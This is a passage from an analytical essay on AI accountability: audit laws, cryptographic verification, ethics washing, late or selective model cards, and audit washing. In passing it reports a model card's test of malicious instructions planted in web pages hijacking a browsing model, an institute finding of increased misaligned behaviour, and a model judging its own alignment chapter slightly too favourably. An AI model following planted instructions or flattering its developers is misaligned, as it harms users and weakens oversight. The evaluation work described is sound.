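A legal duty would at least stop a developer from ending its audits at will. Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York rely more on what companies report about themselves. California's SB 53 requires published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protections, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

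Penalties give companies a reason to report honestly, but a reporting deadline does not help when a company has not noticed the incident. Anthropic did not notice its fourth incident for months. An auditor with access to the logs might have found it sooner. Illinois requires independent audits, as Local Law 144 did, but whether they catch such incidents earlier will depend on who selects the auditors, what they may see and what happens after a bad result.

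### Secrecy, security and cost

Companies object that outside auditors would expose trade secrets. Raji and colleagues reply that every audit system they surveyed gives auditors some access to confidential information, and that this access need not be direct. For its face recognition tests, NIST has companies run their models through a custom interface, so it can measure performance without taking possession of them. Raji and colleagues also suggest that, instead of publishing results in full, a register could list audits with summaries and be open either to everyone or only to people who pass vetting.

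Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. That is a good reason to limit publication, and Anthropic treats it as a reason to give evaluators more access. But each evaluator is another place information can leak from. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

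Cost is a more serious objection for small firms than for the largest developers. One study put the average cost of complying with the financial reporting rules that followed the Enron scandal at $2.2 million per listed company. But even with enough money, finding experts takes time. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but Gyges still considers it understaffed. Raji and colleagues would increase the supply of auditors by accrediting public interest groups, law firms and journalists as well as academics. That would help most with questions like the one in *Gender Shades*. Judging a frontier developer's monitoring takes specialist knowledge, and the people who have it often know the developer's staff.

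Cryptography could reduce the need for trust in some cases. In *Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) use a type of proof that confirms a calculation without revealing its private inputs. The developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The developer then runs the model on a test and issues a proof that the model with this fingerprint earned the reported score. Customers can later check that the model answering them has the same fingerprint. For very large models, producing the proof takes far more computing power than running the test.

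A proof of this kind would expose a developer that had invented an error rate. It would not expose one that had chosen flattering test photographs, because the resulting average would be correct. Paris, Moon and Guo argue in *Don't Trust the Process* that developers can game such proofs. A developer could, for example, train a model on the test questions and still produce a valid proof of its score. To prevent that, someone other than the developer would have to choose the test and keep it secret until the developer had published the model's fingerprint.

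## The charge of ethics washing, against cards and against audits

Some critics go beyond the argument about missing checks and accuse companies of publishing model cards for show. This is usually called ethics washing, which means pretending to act ethically in order to gain trust or avoid regulation. The term is modelled on greenwashing, the same practice with environmental claims.

### What the term covers

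Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, was among the first scholars to use the term "ethics washing". DataEthics.eu's *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation* quotes one of Wagner's examples, from a 2018 conference panel. A member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

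In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Green (2021) defines ethics washing as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulations that would require real concessions. Green cites an ethnography of Silicon Valley, which found that speakers at ethics events routinely described ethics as self-regulation needed to stave off the government. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) contrasts ethics as a reputational asset with ethics as a binding constraint.

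Green's definition depends on the company's purpose, which outsiders can rarely observe. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (2025), therefore define ethics washing by behaviour alone, as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match it. This makes the charge easier to test but also weaker, because a well-meaning but badly organised company could be guilty of it. Biddle and his co-authors leave open how large the mismatch must be, and suggest that a small one may be mere exaggeration.

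### False, unverified and insincere

An accusation of ethics washing often runs together three faults that can occur separately:

- **False.** The skin-tone figures in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* were wrong, but anyone could check them against the cited source, and the authors had no reason to mislead.
- **Unverified.** Epic's accuracy figure for its second sepsis model turned out to be about right, but a hospital could not have known that from the figure alone.
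- **Insincere.** Suppose a company publishes accurate results, which an independent laboratory has confirmed, only to persuade legislators that they need no new law. It ignores the same results when it decides what to sell.

The argument from missing checks concerns only the second fault. Its only premise about the developer's interests, out of four premises in all, is that the developer gains from a good report, which is true of honest developers too. A cynical company is easier to hold to account than a sincere one if outsiders can test only the cynical company's claims. Proof of bad motives would strengthen the case for outside checks but is not necessary to it, and critics who allege bad motives without proof make an accusation the company can easily deny.

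### What would show insincerity

The best evidence of ethics washing would be internal, such as messages in which staff admit that a model card is for show. Outsiders rarely see such messages, so they have to judge by what the company does.

One sign of ethics washing is that a document or an office changes no decision. Biddle and colleagues ask whether an ethics office has power, meaning that other parts of the company depend on it so much that abolishing it would cause serious disruption. Google's external advisory council on AI, announced in March 2019, had no such power. Its members were unpaid outsiders due to meet four times a year, and Google's research teams could ignore their advice. Google dissolved the council after nine days, following criticism of its membership.

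The equivalent question for a card is whether the company would have acted differently if the results had been worse. For example, the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a test of whether malicious instructions planted in web pages could hijack the model while it used a browser. With the safeguards then in place, 6.5% of attempts succeeded, compared with 2.0% for the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic responded by building new safeguards, which stopped every attack in the test, and said it planned to deploy them. This is the company's own account, but it is specific enough for someone with access to confirm.

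Another sign is a card published after the model's release. It comes too late for the first users and suggests that the company did not require a published card before launch, though the tests may still have taken place on time.

Companies may also cite voluntary measures as a reason not to regulate them. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, gives an example in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023). At a 2022 congressional hearing, Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, speaking for industry, called prescriptive regulation premature and supported voluntary frameworks. His testimony fits Green's definition, but someone can sincerely believe that voluntary standards work better. Stronger evidence would be a company using its voluntary reports to argue against a law and then failing to publish them.

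### Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, while advertising that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, set out the promises this appeared to break. At the White House in July 2023, Google had agreed to publish reports on all major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. It made similar commitments under a G7 code that October and at the Seoul summit in May 2024. On April 2, Google told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

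Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated April 16, was six pages long. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it "meager". According to Dataconomy's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford said it was impossible to verify Google's safety commitments with so little information, released so late. A longer report followed in late June.

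In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that the lawmakers also objected to Google's refusal to confirm whether government agencies had tested the model.

In April, Google had called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It now replied that it was keeping its promises and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. But it told Time it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release.

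Google and the lawmakers disagreed partly about what counts as a release. Google called the March version a "preview" and said in its model card that it would publish one detailed technical report per model family, after the models became generally available. The lawmakers wanted Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public could use it. Their definition is better for safety reporting, because calling a model a preview does not protect the people using it.

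Nobody in this dispute showed that the card was false. The stronger complaint is that outsiders had nothing to verify for three weeks, and very little after that. Google's conduct also fits the behavioural definition of ethics washing, since it fell short of a public promise. The evidence about motive is much weaker. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that companies were under growing pressure to be first, and haste would explain a late card as well as bad faith would. Whatever companies intended, their promises did not reliably produce timely reports. OpenAI had also published the card for its Deep Research product weeks late, and it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was not a frontier model.

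### Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Simula's July 2026 analysis compared this card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with others from OpenAI and Google. Its main complaint was that the card presented results in a flattering way. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested a pre-release version of the model and found that it did worse than its predecessors on one measure of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic included the finding but, in Simula's view, placed it "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

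The card partly supports this. Anthropic reproduced the institute's conclusions at length, with their caveats. Its list of key findings mentions the result but plays it down as not "fully novel or actively dangerous", whereas the institute called it "noteworthy". The executive summary omits it, and highlights a record result on an outside test of resistance to malicious instructions without mentioning the weaker browser results described above.

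Simula's published summary is selective too. It doesn't mention that the unfavourable result appeared in only one of the institute's test conditions, or that the institute was unsure what the result meant for real use. Simula also lists a decline in how the model handles self-harm among the problems that Anthropic reported quietly, but the executive summary names that decline openly.

None of this makes the card false. Anthropic can fairly be accused of selective emphasis, but a charge of insincerity is harder to support, since a company determined to hide the result could have left it out. Verification remains a problem. Simula found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark scores, partly because they depended on Anthropic's internal testing systems. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, but said Anthropic gave more information than either about how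 its models compared with others and whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

As an unusual check, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview access to many internal discussions and asked it whether a near-final draft of the alignment chapter was fair. The model answered that it was, and Anthropic remarked that the review was perhaps slightly more positive than the model's list of concerns justified. Such a review may catch omissions, but Anthropic built the model, wrote its instructions and chose what to publish.

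Simula also objected to a safeguard that reduced the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying users. Anthropic had described this safeguard in the first version of the card. Two days later, it announced that the safeguard would instead pass such requests to another model and that Anthropic's apps would notify the user. The card's list of changes doesn't include a reason for the change, but outsiders could object to the original design only because Anthropic had disclosed it.

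### Audits for show

Companies can use an audit in the same way, which critics call audit washing. *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes two cases from the market for hiring software.

HireVue required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading ORCAA's final report on its screening software. Critics accused HireVue of misrepresenting the results. The agreement made that accusation hard to settle in public, because people who had read the report could not freely discuss it. ORCAA's work may have been sound. A company can have good reasons to protect product details, but it could remove them and publish the findings.

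Its competitor pymetrics was much more open. It paid the computer scientists Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove to examine its code and test it on deliberately biased data. They published their full method and results in a paper with several pymetrics employees, which called the work a "cooperative audit". Many researchers signed an open letter objecting when pymetrics marketed it as a peer-reviewed "third-party audit". Strictly, it was a second-party audit, because pymetrics had hired the auditors. The problem was the label, since readers could examine the evidence for themselves.

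Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces, borrowed credibility from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which it had not hired. In 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's software to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, and all 28 matches were wrong. The next year, a three-person panel that Clearview had assembled reported that the company's product was 100% accurate in a test that supposedly followed the ACLU's method. The ACLU rejected the comparison. Its own test had shown what can happen when the right person is missing from the database, whereas Clearview's panel searched for legislators in the company's collection of billions of images from the web, which very likely included pictures of them.

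### What auditors report about their own work

Such cases do not show how common the problem is. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations involved in AI auditing or closely related work. Of the 152 people who answered their survey, 56 had taken part in an audit.

Few of these auditors made their work public. When the survey asked 43 of them for a link to their audit process, seven linked to any documentation and four to results. Several said that client confidentiality prevented them from sharing more. They also could not be confident that an audit would lead to changes. 65% had no commitment from the companies they audited to fix problems within a set time, and 53% lacked the power to require changes before launch. About 80% had recommended changes that the company did not make.

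A company can therefore commission an audit, keep the results private and change nothing. The survey doesn't show how many companies intend to do this, and some of the rejected recommendations may have been impractical. It also relies on self-reports from people with an interest in the outcome. About 95% of respondents wanted the law to require audits, which would bring auditors more work.

The sample has other limits. Ninety respondents were in the United States, 18 in the EU and 16 in the UK, but only one each in Africa, Asia and South America. The researchers worked in English and did not systematically include community-led audits. Only 12 respondents identified themselves as first-party auditors and 11 as third-party auditors, so comparisons between these groups are based on very few people.

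Costanza-Chock and colleagues make six recommendations:

1. Require the owners and operators of AI systems to undergo independent audits against clearly defined standards.
2. Notify people when an algorithm is involved in a decision about them.
3. Require disclosure of the main audit findings so that others can review them.
4. Make real-world harm part of the audit, with standard ways to report incidents and respond to them.
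5. Involve the people whom the system is most likely to harm.
6. Create a formal way to evaluate auditors, and consider accrediting them.

The first four have broad support, but the last two are more contentious. Seventy-five respondents ranked accreditation last among the possible regulations. Opponents fear that it could become a rubber stamp, or exclude journalists and community groups that have exposed serious harms. On the other side, Cathy O'Neil, ORCAA's chief executive, worried that some technically competent auditors were so naive that companies could fool them with narrow audits.

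Auditors also disagreed about whether the law should define an audit. Liz O'Sullivan, then head of the auditing firm Parity, feared that a mandate without a definition would attract disingenuous firms and lead to ethics washing. O'Neil feared that any legal definition would be too narrow. New York's hiring law later supported both fears to some extent, since it prescribes a narrow calculation and lets employers choose who performs it.

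### Objections to the charge

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns critics against the opposite mistake of dismissing ethics itself because companies misuse it. The introduction to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a journal issue that includes a version of the article, describes Bietti's position as a middle ground between ethics washing and ethics bashing.

The charge can also discourage disclosure. Simula could criticise how Anthropic presented an unfavourable result only because Anthropic had published it. Biddle and colleagues hold that ethics washing requires a company to signal a commitment to ethics. If so, a company can escape the charge by promising less. Kawakami and colleagues had already heard that company lawyers discourage the disclosure of known risks. It is unclear how much criticism adds to that caution, and silence can also draw criticism,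 as it did when OpenAI published nothing on GPT-4.1. Critics can reduce the danger by judging a missing report more harshly than a frank one, and by giving credit for disclosure, as Simula did.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more constructive remedy for audits. An audit card would state who the auditors were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It would also give the auditors' justifications, assumptions and limitations. If pymetrics had used one, readers would have seen at once that the company had paid for the audit.

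Staufer and colleagues scored 20 existing evaluation reports from zero to two on each of these points. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for access and 0.15 for integrity, which covers how the auditors were chosen and paid. Only three reports, all from developers, scored above zero on integrity. The seven reports from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute) all scored zero. As with other transparency scores, a badly run audit could still score well. Like a model card, an audit card is a self-report, and someone other than the auditor would have to check it.

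AI Now's more basic objection is that audits can entrench the companies they are meant to restrain. Large technology firms have developed their own auditing tools and helped to shape the field, and they can absorb the expense of complying, while people with far fewer resources have to find the harm. AI Now's Sarah Myers West called this "a fairly weak foundation" for policy in 2023. Audits may also draw attention away from stricter rules and from whether a system should exist at all. For example, face recognition could be an unjust way to watch a crowd even if it passed every accuracy test.

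Independent auditors cannot answer that question by measuring error rates more carefully. But someone must also check whether companies obey a ban or a strict limit. AI Now itself contrasts broad audits with narrower inspections by regulators, such as the Australian competition authority's examination of the ranking algorithm on the travel site Trivago, which tested the company's conduct against a clear legal standard. The objection is strongest against audits that lack such a standard, or that governments accept in place of one.
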